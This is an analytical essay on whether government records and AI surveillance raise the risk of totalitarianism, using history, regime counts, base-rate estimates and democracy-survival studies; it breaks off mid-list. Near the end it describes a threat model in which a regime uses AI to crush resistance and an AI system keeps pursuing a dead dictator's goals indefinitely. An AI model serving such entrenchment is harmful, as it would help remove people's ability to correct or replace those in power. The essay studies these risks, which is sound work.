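# Government Record-Keeping, AI Surveillance and the Risk of Totalitarianism

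## The argument from long record-keeping and the main reply to it

Administrative records are information on named people that a state keeps to tax, conscript, count, pay or license them. Almost every government keeps such records, and many have done so for centuries. Only a handful of those governments have become totalitarian, meaning dictatorships that try to control all of social life and not only politics. Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search their records, join them together and draw conclusions from them, and writers disagree about whether this makes totalitarian rule more likely, or worse where it exists. Some argue that there is little reason to expect totalitarianism now, because so few states have become totalitarian in their long history of keeping records. The usual reply is that the old files did limited harm largely because nobody could read them all,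 and that AI removes that limit.

### How old official records are

Governments usually made the earliest lists to collect tax. The Roman state counted its subjects, and the Gospel of Luke places the birth of Jesus during one such count under Augustus. In India, village accountants called patwaris recorded landholdings and dues before British rule. Ming and Qing China had the pao-chia, which grouped neighbouring households and held each group responsible for its members. In 1086 William the Conqueror's commissioners compiled the Domesday Book, a survey of who held land in England and what it was worth. From 1538 the English crown required every parish to record its baptisms, marriages and burials, and in 1792 revolutionary France transferred the equivalent registers from priests to town halls. Around the middle of the nineteenth century, Belgium and the Netherlands set up population registers,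 which are continuously updated official lists of residents with their addresses and family ties. Sweden introduced personal identity numbers in 1947, and most population registers now include them. These numbers let officials find the same person in many files.

This long history is less uniform than it looks, as the historian of India C. A. Bayly argues in his foreword to Breckenridge and Szreter's *Registration and Recognition* (2012), a world history of how states and other bodies have documented people. The patwaris mostly recorded what he calls "collective persons", such as caste groups and local brotherhoods. Churches, manors and temples, which had only loose ties to the ruler, did much of the registering. Most broad state censuses date from after 1800, and colonial governments registered individuals only occasionally because they had little interest in them as individuals. The claim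 that states have kept files on their people for centuries is therefore true of paper records of land, households and baptisms, most of them held locally. Central files that follow each person from birth to death are much more recent.

Bayly is also wary of calling registration good or bad in itself. It served gross oppression in Nazi Europe, but in the British Caribbean, slave registers gave abolitionists evidence to use against slavery. He thinks its effects depended on the rulers' ideology, power and aims.

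### Totalitarian and authoritarian regimes

The best-known definition of totalitarianism comes from two political scientists, Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski, who described it as a "syndrome" of six traits that support one another. *The Totalitarian Syndrome* gives the wording of their 1965 edition, which in substance runs:

1. an elaborate ideology that covers the whole of life;
2. a single mass party, typically under one man;
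3. a system of terror, which the party or a secret police carries out;
4. near complete control of mass communication;
5. the same control of weapons;
6. central direction of the economy.

Record-keeping is not among the six traits of totalitarian dictatorship that Friedrich and Brzezinski list, though a secret police needs files. Brooker notes in *Theories of NonDemocratic Government* that they held four of the six to have a technological dimension. *The General Characteristics of Totalitarian Dictatorship* (Friedrich and Brzezinski 1969) calls the system "the adaptation of autocracy to twentieth-century industrial society". If they were right, a medieval king with a perfect tax roll could not have built a totalitarian state, because he had no radio and no modern police. The centuries before the First World War would then tell us very little about whether records are safe, since totalitarianism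 was impossible for other reasons.

Juan Linz, a political scientist who began from the case of Franco's Spain, distinguished totalitarian from authoritarian rule along four dimensions. *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*, by Linz and Stepan, describes the two types roughly as follows.

| | Authoritarian | Totalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralism | Limited in politics, often wide in the economy and society | Almost none; the official party has a monopoly of power |
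| Ideology | No guiding ideology, only a characteristic mentality | An elaborate ideology with a utopia that people can supposedly reach |
| Mobilisation | Little, except in some periods | Extensive, through compulsory organisations |
| Leadership | Loosely defined powers that the ruler uses in fairly predictable ways | No defined limits, and great unpredictability for elites and ordinary people alike |

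Many writers use "authoritarian" more broadly, for any government not answerable to free elections, and treat totalitarian regimes as the extreme cases. The broader sense is more convenient for discussing surveillance, because a government can watch its population closely without offering it a utopia.

The totalitarian group is small however one draws the boundary. Linz and Stepan counted nine of 125 non-democracies as close to the totalitarian pole between 1978 and 1987. Hannah Arendt, who wrote *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), was stricter. By Brooker's account, she counted only Germany from 1938 and the Soviet Union after 1929, and treated the new communist states of Eastern Europe as extensions of the Soviet movement.

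### Onset, severity and durability

Records and AI could affect a totalitarian regime in different ways, and evidence about one of them can be quite useless for another.

*Onset* is whether such a regime arises. Germany's Weimar Republic gave way to Hitler in 1933, after a lost war, hyperinflation and mass unemployment, and the usual explanations do not include card files. *Severity* is how much harm the regime does. Police terror in the Soviet Union fell after Stalin died in 1953, though the same party stayed in power with the same archives. *Durability* is how long the regime lasts. The Nazi regime lasted twelve years, until foreign armies destroyed it, while the Soviet regime lasted about seven decades.

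A register may therefore play no part in a dictatorship's rise and still help it find its victims, as happened in parts of wartime Europe. Evidence that registers do not bring dictators to power concerns only onset and leaves the other two outcomes open.

### The track-record argument

The argument from experience has the following structure:

1. States have long kept records on named people, and nearly all states do so today.
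2. Very few of these states have undergone totalitarian consolidation, the process by which a ruler or party removes the remaining checks on its power and secures it.
3. AI surveillance is more of the same: an old activity, done faster and at lower cost.
4. Therefore AI surveillance adds little to the danger of totalitarianism.

This argument is a reconstruction. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni came close to asserting premises 1 and 2 in the late 1990s, and the legal scholar William Simon later attacked the idea that surveillance leads step by step to catastrophe. Neither was writing about today's AI systems. Anyone who uses their work as reassurance about those systems has to add premise 3, the premise that critics of AI surveillance reject most directly.

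Premise 1 needs the historians' qualification about what the older records contained. Premise 2 is hard to deny as a statement about frequency, but some civil libertarians think totalitarianism is the wrong harm to count. Salon's *Privacy pleas* (1999), a hostile review of Etzioni's book *The Limits of Privacy*, grants for the sake of argument that society may survive pervasive government access to private affairs, but argues that individuals would still be in danger. It cites a warning by Robert Jackson, later a Supreme Court justice, that there are so many offences that a prosecutor can proceed by "picking the man and then searching the law books". Such harm can occur in a country that never comes near totalitarian rule.

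The argument also has a logical gap, even if all three premises are true. It needs to compare how often states with extensive records turn totalitarian, P(T | R), with how often states without them do, P(T | not R). Premises 1 and 2 concern only P(T | R), and because nearly every modern state keeps records, there are hardly any cases for estimating P(T | not R). A low rate among record-keeping states shows that records are not sufficient for totalitarianism, but it is compatible both with records having no effect and with records doubling a small risk.

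Etzioni's own reasoning makes it hard for him, or for anyone who cites him as reassurance, to dismiss totalitarianism because it is rare. In arguing for government access to encrypted messages, he wrote, as Salon quotes him, that events with "a very low probability but a very high disutility" deserve as much attention as more likely but milder ones. He had nuclear terrorism in mind, but a totalitarian government fits the description just as well. The reviewer dismisses this reasoning as a version of Pascal's wager, in which a sufficiently terrible outcome justifies any measure. He therefore cannot easily rest the case against surveillance on how terrible totalitarianism would be.

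### Etzioni and Simon on slippery slopes

Etzioni was a communitarian, meaning he thought liberal societies give individual rights too much weight against the common good. *The Limits of Privacy* (1999) defended a national identity card for the United States. Its claim that "Cards do not transform democratic societies into totalitarian ones" reached a wider audience through the journalist Alan Ehrenhalt, whose column from *Governing* magazine is included in *National Identity Cards*, a University of Vermont file of material for student debaters. Ehrenhalt added that identity cards are a tool of totalitarian governments, as whips are a tool of torturers, but whips do not cause torture. Etzioni also pointed out that citizens of many countries, "including democracies", already have to carry such documents, in a passage quoted by a critical article from FEE, a libertarian foundation.

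Opponents worried instead about what would follow the card. The Cato Institute's *National ID Cards* predicts that pressure would build to make people show the card on any occasion, and cites as proof that police in countries with such cards have acquired the power to demand identification at will. This is evidence of function creep, the use of records for purposes other than those officials collected them for. It is much weaker evidence that ID cards lead to dictatorship, since some of those countries have been democracies for generations.

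In *How democracy is preserved*, a 2002 article for The Christian Science Monitor, Etzioni argued that democracy is in danger when governments fail to meet urgent public needs, and that safety measures protect it by calming people down. In the polls he cited, 59 per cent of Americans favoured giving up some liberties shortly after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, and 52 per cent did a month later. About two-thirds were willing to sacrifice some civil liberties just after the attacks of September 2001, and about four in ten were in a later poll with a different question. He wrote that democracy, "once firmly established", has almost never fallen through internal developments, and that the one notable exception, Weimar, fell because of inaction. He repeated the general claim in *How liberty is lost*, a chapter first printed in 2018.

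This is less solid than it sounds. One can always say of a democracy that fell that it was never "firmly established". Weimar was only fourteen years old when it fell. But Chile and Uruguay had decades of elected government behind them when their own armed forces took over in 1973, although the regimes that followed were authoritarian in Linz's sense and not totalitarian. "Inaction" is also an odd word for the last Weimar governments, which ruled largely by emergency decree. And the polls measure what frightened people tell pollsters, not what a government does with its new powers after the fear has passed. Etzioni's narrow point about onset still holds, because it is difficult to name a democracy that identity cards destroyed.

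In a Boston Review essay from around 2014, Simon more broadly attacks what he calls the "paranoid style" in writing about privacy. He objects to condemning a present-day practice because it resembles something in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, to treating all social pressure as sinister, and to slippery-slope arguments. He says one can make a slippery-slope argument against virtually any kind of law enforcement, since most police powers intrude on privacy and most are open to abuse. He would ask instead whether a practice identifies wrongdoers effectively, whether its burden on law-abiding people is fairly distributed, and whether officials are accountable for designing and running it lawfully.

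Simon thinks broad electronic surveillance can do better on these tests than old-fashioned policing. A red-light camera is more reliable than an officer's eyesight, and it can be set to record only violations. Surveillance of everybody spreads the burden, so abuse is more likely to provoke effective protest. He also says that anyone who can read the algorithm can fully understand the practice, whereas nobody can fully inspect a policeman's hunches.

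That last advantage is weaker today. Simon had in mind "fully specified algorithms", rules that a programmer has written out, but present-day AI models learn their behaviour from data, and publishing the code does not show why a model flagged one person and not another. His test of accountability is sensible for a working democracy, but a ruler who is consolidating power sets out to remove that accountability, and a surveillance system that passes the test one year may be in other hands the next. Salon's reviewer had already accused Etzioni of the same fault, assuming throughout that the government means well.

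### Garfinkel's two histories of privacy

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, takes a position between the two camps. He distinguishes social privacy from institutional privacy. People lose social privacy when neighbours, relatives or colleagues learn things they would rather keep to themselves, and institutional privacy when governments or companies learn them.

Garfinkel argues that over the past two centuries people have gained privacy from those around them and lost privacy from institutions. Before industrialisation, most families slept in one room, strangers were rare, and few people could look anything up without asking somebody. Gossip enforced strict norms, and for a family living near subsistence, the disapproval of neighbours could be fatal. Wealth, trains, cars, letters and eventually the internet gave people more room to live unobserved by those around them. Over the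 same period, institutions that had known almost nothing about individuals came to know a great deal. A king of France in 1400 would have struggled even to find out how many subjects he had. Garfinkel guesses that the overall change has benefited most people in most places, with exceptions for those who lived under unrestrained institutions, such as East Germans and the Uighurs of Xinjiang.

Garfinkel's history supports the track-record argument more than most writing on privacy does, but he shares the worry about AI for two reasons. First, AI makes it cheaper to draw conclusions from data. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, needed hundreds of thousands of employees and part-time informants, and Garfinkel asks, as a thought experiment, what would follow if a government could do the same for a hundredth of the cost. Second, AI can draw conclusions that no human analyst would have reached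 from the same data, such as a personality profile from a list of Facebook likes. He therefore finds long experience with records reassuring about the past but only weak evidence about what comes next.

### The reply that AI has no precedent

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Jon Penney, a legal scholar, go further and deny premise 3 outright. In their July 2026 Guardian article, *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, they write that there are "no real historical precursors" to AI surveillance. The FBI's pursuit of alleged communists in the 1950s and 1960s, which used wiretaps, opened mail, informants and paper index cards, looks archaic beside it, as does the Stasi's network of human watchers.

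Their reasoning depends on distinguishing linkage, which joins records about the same person from separate files, from analysis, which draws conclusions from records, such as who somebody's associates are or what that person believes. Schneier and Penney concede that computers have long let organisations collect people's locations, contacts and purchases. They say AI adds the ability to go through the content of communications and answer complicated questions about a person's movements and activities, which used to require human analysts. Their example from China shows linkage in its simplest form. A man named Lao Duan lost his job and could not repay his loans, and the authorities blacklisted him. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at an intersection, and a billboard displayed his face, name and citizen number and said he was untrustworthy. Because his debt record, photograph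 and identity number had been joined in one file, he could be penalised without an official having to look for him.

*The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) describes analysis as a bottleneck, because governments and companies have for years collected far more data than they could interpret. Yank-Jacobs borrows former OpenAI researcher Zoe Hitzig's contrast between surveillance, which tracks what people do, and spying, which works out what they intend, and argues that AI turns surveillance into spying. On this view, existing stores of data became more dangerous even if nothing was added to them.

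Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, stressed in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that powerful AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. He had an interest in saying so, since his company was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance and risked losing the contract. But he was also describing harm that his own product could do, which sellers don't usually exaggerate.

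The reply's claim of "no precursors" is probably too strong. Szreter (2013), in an extract written with his co-editor Keith Breckenridge, described the combination of biometric identification, searchable and linkable databases, and commercial suppliers as "an extraordinary conjuncture in the history of identity registration". That was years before today's AI models, which suggests a break in several stages, of which AI is the latest. Some of what AI adds is also just lower costs, which a defender of premise 3 can fairly call more of the same. It is harder to explain why a large enough reduction should not matter, since the wages of clerks and informers were one of the main things that kept earlier governments from reading everything they had.

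If nothing in the past resembles AI surveillance, then no one can cite either the mild record of democracies with registers as reassurance or the Stasi as a warning. The case has to rest on direct evidence of what these systems do.

Schneier and Penney are chiefly concerned with chilling effects, in which people who expect to be watched censor themselves, conform, and stop trying unpopular ways of living. They observe that same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana use went from immoral and illegal, to moral but illegal, to moral and legal, and that this change needed a counterculture willing to break the rules in the meantime. A country could lose such experiments and countercultures and still hold free elections. Someone who fully accepts their argument might therefore still accept the conclusion of the track-record argument, at least about the onset of totalitarianism.

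### Reassurance, stored data and restraint

Both sides appeal to the same past, and they use it for different purposes.

Etzioni uses the long history of government record-keeping as reassurance. Many states kept records and few became totalitarian, so record-keeping, on this view, is not the cause. The argument concerns how totalitarianism begins, and it is only as strong as the resemblance between the old records and the new.

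A government also inherits the data its predecessors collected, even if it did not use that data to gain power. Garfinkel remarks that officials can collect information for good reasons and that others can abuse it later. On this argument, a long history of careful record-keeping makes a country less safe, because it leaves more data to inherit. The effect would appear in how severe a repressive regime is, and perhaps in how long it lasts, so a count of how often democracies collapse would miss it. AI makes more of the inherited data usable, including old and badly organised files.

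Finally, centuries of record-keeping have produced rules about who may open a file, courts that enforce them, and citizens who expect both. Salon's reviewer reads the American Bill of Rights, including its ban on general searches, as a set of such restraints, whose framers had already weighed the benefits and drawbacks. If such restraints explain why records did so little damage in democracies, that track record will last only as long as the restraints do. Some of them may have been practical rather than legal. Agencies that kept separate paper files in separate buildings unintentionally protected people from having their records linked. Engineers can now recreate part of that protection deliberately. Garfinkel describes Estonian researchers who used a cryptographic method to find out from education and tax records whether students with jobs were less likely to graduate, without either agency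 handing over its data.

The laws have a gap where AI is most useful. In the United States, as Amodei points out, the government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) adds that there are few federal limits on what the government may do with the commercial data it obtains, and that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not explicitly rule out the practice.

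## Counts of totalitarian regimes and the forecasts built on them

Scholars who use the concept of totalitarianism largely agree on about six regimes. Some add others that their colleagues would call merely authoritarian, for a total of about fourteen. The track-record argument holds for either list, since even fourteen is a small number compared with all the states that have kept records. The choice of list matters more for forecasting, because estimating a probability requires deciding which cases to count, out of how many states, and over what period.

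### The regimes and their dates

| Regime | In power | Who calls it totalitarian | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1917–1991 | Most scholars, at least for 1929–1953 | Stalin died and his successors cut back the terror; the party lost power in 1991 |
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945 | Most | Foreign armies defeated it |
| Albania under Hoxha | 1944–1985 | Most | Hoxha died; communist rule collapsed a few years later |
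| North Korea | 1948– | Most | Still in power |
| China under Mao | 1949–1976 | Most | Mao died and Deng Xiaoping relaxed control |
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge | 1975–1979 | Most | Vietnam invaded |
| Fascist Italy | 1922–1943 | Some | The king dismissed Mussolini after the Allies landed |
| Franco's Spain | 1939–1975 | Some, mainly for the first ten or twenty years | Control loosened; democracy followed Franco's death |
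| Wartime Japan | about 1940–1945 | Some | Foreign armies defeated it |
| Ba'athist Syria | 1963–2024 | Some | Rebels overthrew it |
| Ba'athist Iraq | 1968–2003 | Some | The United States and its allies invaded |
| Somalia under Siad Barre | 1969–1991 | Some | Rebels overthrew it |
| Ethiopia under the Derg and Mengistu | 1974–1991 | Some | Rebels overthrew it |
| Communist Afghanistan | 1978–1992 | Some | Rebels overthrew it after Soviet aid stopped |

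The total depends on the definition. Arendt accepted only two cases. Adding the communist governments that ruled Eastern Europe under Soviet protection brings the longer list to about twenty. Linz and Stepan's nine cases near the totalitarian pole all come from 1978 to 1987, after Hitler, Stalin and Mao had died. A few historians reject the label even for Stalin's Soviet Union, arguing that no government has ever had total control.

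It is as unclear how long totalitarian regimes lasted as which regimes count. Soviet totalitarianism lasted about 24 years if it ended with Stalin and 74 if it ended with the Soviet Union. China may belong on the list twice. In an interview for the Kellogg Institute, the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China today is closer to totalitarianism than to authoritarianism, though his interviewer leaves open whether he goes too far. In an early essay, *Totalitarianism* (1994), the economist Bryan Caplan described medieval Christianity as the West's first totalitarian civilisation. Few would agree, but by that definition totalitarianism lasted for centuries, and the common claim that such regimes are short-lived would be false.

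### Whether their short lives were an accident

Caplan later wrote the best-known essay on whether totalitarianism could last, a chapter for a book on global catastrophes. In highlights he posted on Econlib (2005), he says the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last long, and asks whether their short duration was "inherent or accidental". If totalitarian rule always destroys itself within a few decades, it is terrible for one or two generations but does not threaten the long-term future. But a later regime might learn from the mistakes of the last century's regimes and last longer if those regimes were merely unlucky.

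Caplan's own answer is based on succession. None of the dictators who ran the six core regimes at their most violent lost power to an uprising. Stalin, Mao, Hoxha and Kim Il Sung died in office, and foreign armies removed Hitler and Pol Pot. The Soviet and Chinese regimes became milder because the next leaders wanted something different, which Caplan thinks was partly because they could see richer and freer countries abroad. A totalitarian state could shut out such influences, but it would then fall behind its rivals. He concludes that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals to fall behind. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, a reader summarises his view as saying that such regimes could last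 indefinitely if the successors were as ruthless as the founders.

North Korea is some evidence that he is right. It has passed power down the same family twice, has kept most foreign influence out, and has fallen very far behind South Korea without collapsing. One surviving regime out of six does not prove much, but it counts against the idea that totalitarian regimes are inherently short-lived.

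In *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare names internal resistance as a third force that has ended totalitarian regimes, along with foreign enemies and succession. The table supports this only for the longer list, where rebels won in Syria, Somalia, Ethiopia and Afghanistan. This may be partly a matter of definition. Scholars tend to leave a government off the strict list if it cannot hold its own provinces, because it never had total control. The strict list then seems to show that nobody can overthrow a totalitarian regime from within.

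Some doubt that any regime could be permanent. An evolutionary psychologist argues in a forum discussion titled *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* that rulers and subjects would both keep evolving over thousands of generations, and that the subjects would eventually find weaknesses in any fixed system of control. This is a reasonable objection to the idea of a permanent regime, but it doesn't rule out one that lasts three hundred years.

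How long a regime lasts is also separate from how many people it kills. Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, estimates that these governments killed over 100 million civilians, but says that only a small fraction of the brutality was needed to keep power and that most of it served to remake human beings. The Khmer Rouge held Cambodia for under four years and killed about a quarter of its people.

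### A worked base rate

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases one treats as comparable. A convenient unit for measuring the onset of totalitarian regimes is the country-century, which is one country observed for a hundred years, or two countries for fifty years each. If *n* regimes arose during *E* country-centuries, the estimated rate is *n*/*E*, and the chance that a given country turns totalitarian at least once in a century is 1 − e^(−*n*/*E*), which is close to *n*/*E* when the rate is small.

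For democracies, the value of *E* comes from a published dataset. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), by Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao, uses 5,563 country-years between 1920 and 2019, or about 56 country-centuries. The other values of *E* below are round numbers chosen for illustration, such as 150 country-centuries for an average of 120 independent states over the 125 years since 1900. The last column gives a 95 per cent interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the count if each case arose independently.

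| Reference class | Country-centuries | Regimes arising | Rate per 100 country-centuries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states since 1500 | 1,000 (illustrative) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| All states since 1900 | 150 (illustrative) | 6 | 4 | 1.5 to 9 |
| All states since 1900, longer list | 150 (illustrative) | 14 | 9 | 5 to 16 |
| Industrial states since 1900 | 30 (illustrative) | 1 (Germany) | 3 | 0.1 to 19 |
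| Democracies, 1920–2019 | 56 | 1 (Germany) | 2 | 0.05 to 10 |
| Rich democracies since 1950 | 15 (illustrative) | 0 | 0 | 0 to 20 |

The estimates run from zero to 9 per cent per country per century, and no single one is correct. Starting in 1500 makes totalitarianism look very rare because it adds four centuries in which, if Friedrich and Brzezinski were right about the technology it needs, it could not have happened. Including Italy and Japan among the industrial states triples the rate for that group. Reference classes closer to the case of interest contain less data. Rich democracies are most like the countries whose citizens now worry about AI surveillance, and none of them has become totalitarian, but the group is so small that there could easily have been no cases even if the true risk were nearly one in five per century.

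Even when the rate per country is low, it can be nearly certain that some countries will become totalitarian. At 4 per 100 country-centuries, a world of about 180 states would produce roughly seven new totalitarian regimes on average in the next hundred years, and the chance of none is below one in a thousand.

### Copied regimes and new technologies

The intervals in the table are too narrow because the cases are not independent. Soviet occupation forces put Kim Il Sung in charge of North Korea. The Chinese party grew up with Soviet help, Hoxha modelled Albania on Stalin's system, and the Khmer Rouge admired Mao and received Chinese aid. Brownlee and Miao note that Hitler tried to seize Bavaria a year after Mussolini's March on Rome. The six core regimes arguably have only two independent origins, Lenin's revolution and Mussolini's, though even the fascists presented themselves as the answer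 to the communists. Counting only two cases in 150 country-centuries lowers the estimate to about 1.3 per hundred, with an interval from 0.2 to 5.

A long period without new totalitarian regimes is not very reassuring. If these regimes copy and install one another, they come in clusters, and long gaps between clusters are to be expected. The average rate then understates how bad things become once one regime succeeds and others imitate it.

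New technology raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose a statistician in 1900 had estimated the risk from the record since 1500, which covers 850 country-centuries on the table's illustrative figures. Because that record contained no totalitarian regimes, the upper limit for the true rate would have been about 0.35 per hundred country-centuries. The rate over the following 125 years was at least ten times that limit. The statistician's arithmetic would have been correct, but radio, mass parties and modern police had changed the process that produced the data. A commenter in the forum discussion writes that, according to historians, new technologies enabled the totalitarian governments of the last century, and that later technologies could shift the balance towards central power again.

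The statistician's error shows that a base rate from before a major technology is only as reliable as the assumption that the technology doesn't change the rate. That assumption is premise 3 of the track-record argument. The count cannot be used to support it, because any forecast from the count already relies on it. The error does not show that AI will raise the rate, since many inventions did not change it and some may have lowered it.

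Most of the concern about AI is about how long a totalitarian regime would last, and the sample for estimating that is only six regimes, one of which has not ended.

### Tyrannophobia

In *Tyrannophobia*, the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2009) point out that fear of dictatorship is a dominant theme of American politics, although no dictatorship has ever existed in the United States "or even been likely". They find it implausible that the fear itself has prevented one and think the evidence for other explanations is better. They conclude that tyrannophobia is an irrational attitude that has obstructed needed institutional reform.

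Posner kept to this view in *Is America Heading Toward Dictatorship?* (2015), where he answered no and joked that this put him in a minority of "maybe, two people". In a later blog post, *Tyrannophobia in the Age of Trump*, he said that it was time to revisit the old paper and that tyrannophobia was "now definitely a thing". As an example, he quoted a commentator who said of Donald Trump that Hitler wasn't Hitler "until he was".

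The quip has more merit than Posner allows. When he and Vermeule wrote, Americans had gone about 220 years without a dictator, or 2.2 country-centuries with no cases. By the method used in the table, that record is compatible with any rate up to about 1.4 dictatorships per century. One country's past cannot show that a dictatorship there was unlikely, so the case for reassurance has to come from comparing many countries.

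In *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), the political scientist Daniel Treisman used historical data to estimate the risk of democratic breakdown. His estimates for the United States were extremely low, far below those for any democracy that has failed.

### Wealth and the survival of democracies

Brownlee and Miao wanted to know whether Turkey, a fairly prosperous country where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan gradually dismantled democracy, was an exception or an early warning. They modelled the yearly chance that a democracy breaks down, using a century of data and several measures of democracy. The strongest predictor was national income per head, leaving out income from oil and similar resources. For an average democracy of the early twenty-first century, the model gives these chances of surviving for twenty years:

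| Income per head | Chance of surviving 20 years |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | a little over one in three |
| $5,000 | 60% |
| $10,000 | 75% |
| $20,000 | 97% |

The odds become favourable at around $16,400 in 2017 dollars, roughly Argentina's income in 1975. Earlier researchers had found that no democracy richer than that had ever fallen, but Turkey was about 70 per cent richer when its democracy broke down. Still, nearly three-quarters of the breakdowns between 2000 and 2019 happened in countries with less than half of Argentina's 1975 income. Military coups had become rarer and takeovers by elected leaders more common, and on balance democracies were slightly safer than before. The risk was much higher between the world wars, by about two percentage points a year.

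They also looked at democratic backsliding, in which a government weakens democratic institutions without abolishing elections. They counted 28 democratic breakdowns from 2000 to 2019, and by their measure 20 of those were not preceded by backsliding. Twenty-two countries backslid and remained democracies. They think this is because a leader who won office against rival parties still has to beat them, and also loses former supporters who will not follow him into open dictatorship. But they cite a study that found the opposite, with more than two-thirds of backsliding democracies eventually breaking down. The result depends a lot on how researchers measure backsliding and how long they follow each country.

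A survival rate of 97 per cent over twenty years implies a larger risk over longer periods or across many countries. If the rate held for a century, a democracy's chance of survival would be 0.97 to the fifth power, or 86 per cent. Among forty such democracies with independent risks, the chance that at least one breaks down within twenty years is about 70 per cent. But breakdown is a much broader outcome than totalitarianism, and none of the 28 recent breakdowns produced a regime that scholars usually classify as totalitarian. This is the best evidence for the narrow claim that rich democracies are unlikely to become totalitarian.

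The choice of reference class also affects the forecast. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) puts the half-life of a democratic constitution adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years, so only about 42 per cent last for twenty. A forecaster who starts from constitutions would therefore begin at 42 per cent, and one who starts from rich democracies at 97 per cent, for the same country. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since a country can replace one democratic constitution with another and remain a democracy, as France did in 1958.

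Wealth may also protect democracies less than it seems to. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century*, found that economic inequality is one of the strongest predictors of where democracy erodes, and that even rich, old democracies are vulnerable if they are very unequal.

Tom Ginsburg, a law professor, had already argued with Huq in *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (2018) that a democracy can decay in two ways. "Authoritarian reversion" is a rapid and nearly complete collapse, while "constitutional retrogression" is a gradual erosion of elections, free speech and the rule of law together. They find that the risk of reversion has fallen and the risk of retrogression has risen. In his reply to Brownlee and Miao, *The Value of "Tyrannophobia"* (2022), Ginsburg accepts that wealth protects democracies from dying, but objects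 that Brownlee and Miao do not separate breakdown from backsliding sharply enough. He says that erosion is what people should fear, since the United States could lose a great deal without a full collapse.

His last point is also aimed at Posner and Vermeule. He thinks tyrannophobia is "endogenous to democratic survival", meaning that fear of tyranny helps democracies survive. If so, the low rate of collapse partly reflects people worrying, suing, marching and voting, and it would no longer hold if they took it as a reason to stop worrying. Posner and Vermeule had called this idea implausible. It is hard to test because researchers have no democracy with citizens indifferent to tyranny to use as a comparison. In their rebuttal, *A Quiet Consensus*, Brownlee and Miao say their critics' points prompted useful extensions but do not change the basic conclusions, and they warn against wasting time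 and money on "chasing authoritarian ghosts".

### The number of autocracies today

Brownlee and Miao's finding applies to people who live in a rich democracy, and most people do not. The most widely used figures come from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which asks thousands of experts to score countries on hundreds of features of democracy. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. About 74 per cent of the world's people live in the autocracies. The number of closed autocracies, the most repressive of the institute's four categories, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35, and they hold 28 per cent of the world's population.

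These figures show how many governments could use AI surveillance without first overthrowing a democracy, but they are not a count of totalitarian regimes. The closed autocracies include North Korea, but also Saudi Arabia and Haiti, and Haiti's government is too weak to control much. The billions of people under autocratic governments already live in dictatorships, so the open questions for them are how harsh those dictatorships will become and how long they will last.

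The report also bears on the dispute about the United States, which lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025 for the first time in over fifty years. Nord and colleagues call the speed of the decline unprecedented in modern history. The legislature's constraints on the president weakened most, with their score falling by a third in one year. Elections remained largely unaffected, so the institute still classes the country as an electoral democracy. This is close to the severe erosion without breakdown that Ginsburg described in 2022. It is also consistent so far with Brownlee and Miao's prediction that rich democracies do not collapse.

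*Global Challenges to Democracy* summarises Little and Meng's objections that V-Dem's scores rely on experts' subjective judgements instead of observable facts, and that the experts may have become stricter over time. V-Dem's margin of error puts the number of democracies anywhere from 74 to 95. Our World in Data (2022, updated April 2026) compares the leading measures and finds the decline real and substantial, but also uncertain and limited.

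### Caplan's 5 per cent

A few writers have also estimated the probability of the worst case. Caplan gives a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this involves guesswork, and he adds conditional estimates, which are more informative than the overall figure.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
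|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same technology under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Nearly all the risk in Caplan's estimate comes from world government. If one ignores the outcomes between the last two rows, his 5 per cent figure implies a probability of about 20 per cent for a single world state, since 0.20 × 25 + 0.80 × 0.1 is roughly 5. By his reasoning, someone who thinks a world state is much less likely than that should have a much lower estimate of the overall risk. His genetic scenarios reflect his concern with succession, because a government that controlled the screening could breed obedient subjects and successors with the resolve to maintain its rule.

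Five per cent spread evenly over ten centuries is about half a per cent per century. None of the conditions concerns records or AI, but an earlier version of the 80,000 Hours article lists better surveillance among the changes Caplan thinks could make totalitarianism more stable.

### The 80,000 Hours estimate

Clare's article for 80,000 Hours focuses on how AI could lead to "stable totalitarianism", a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries or forever. Such a regime would have to emerge, dominate all or a large part of the world, and entrench itself. Clare thinks AI might remove each of the obstacles that stopped earlier dictators. A regime with a large lead in AI could defeat foreign rivals. It could use surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons to crush resistance before it became organised. A dictator could also solve the succession problem by instructing an AI system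 to keep pursuing his goals after his death, with many copies and error-correcting software to stop those goals from drifting.

His estimate for roughly the next century multiplies three guesses:

1. a 25 per cent chance that future technologies make entrenchment technically possible;
2. a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group tries to use them for it;
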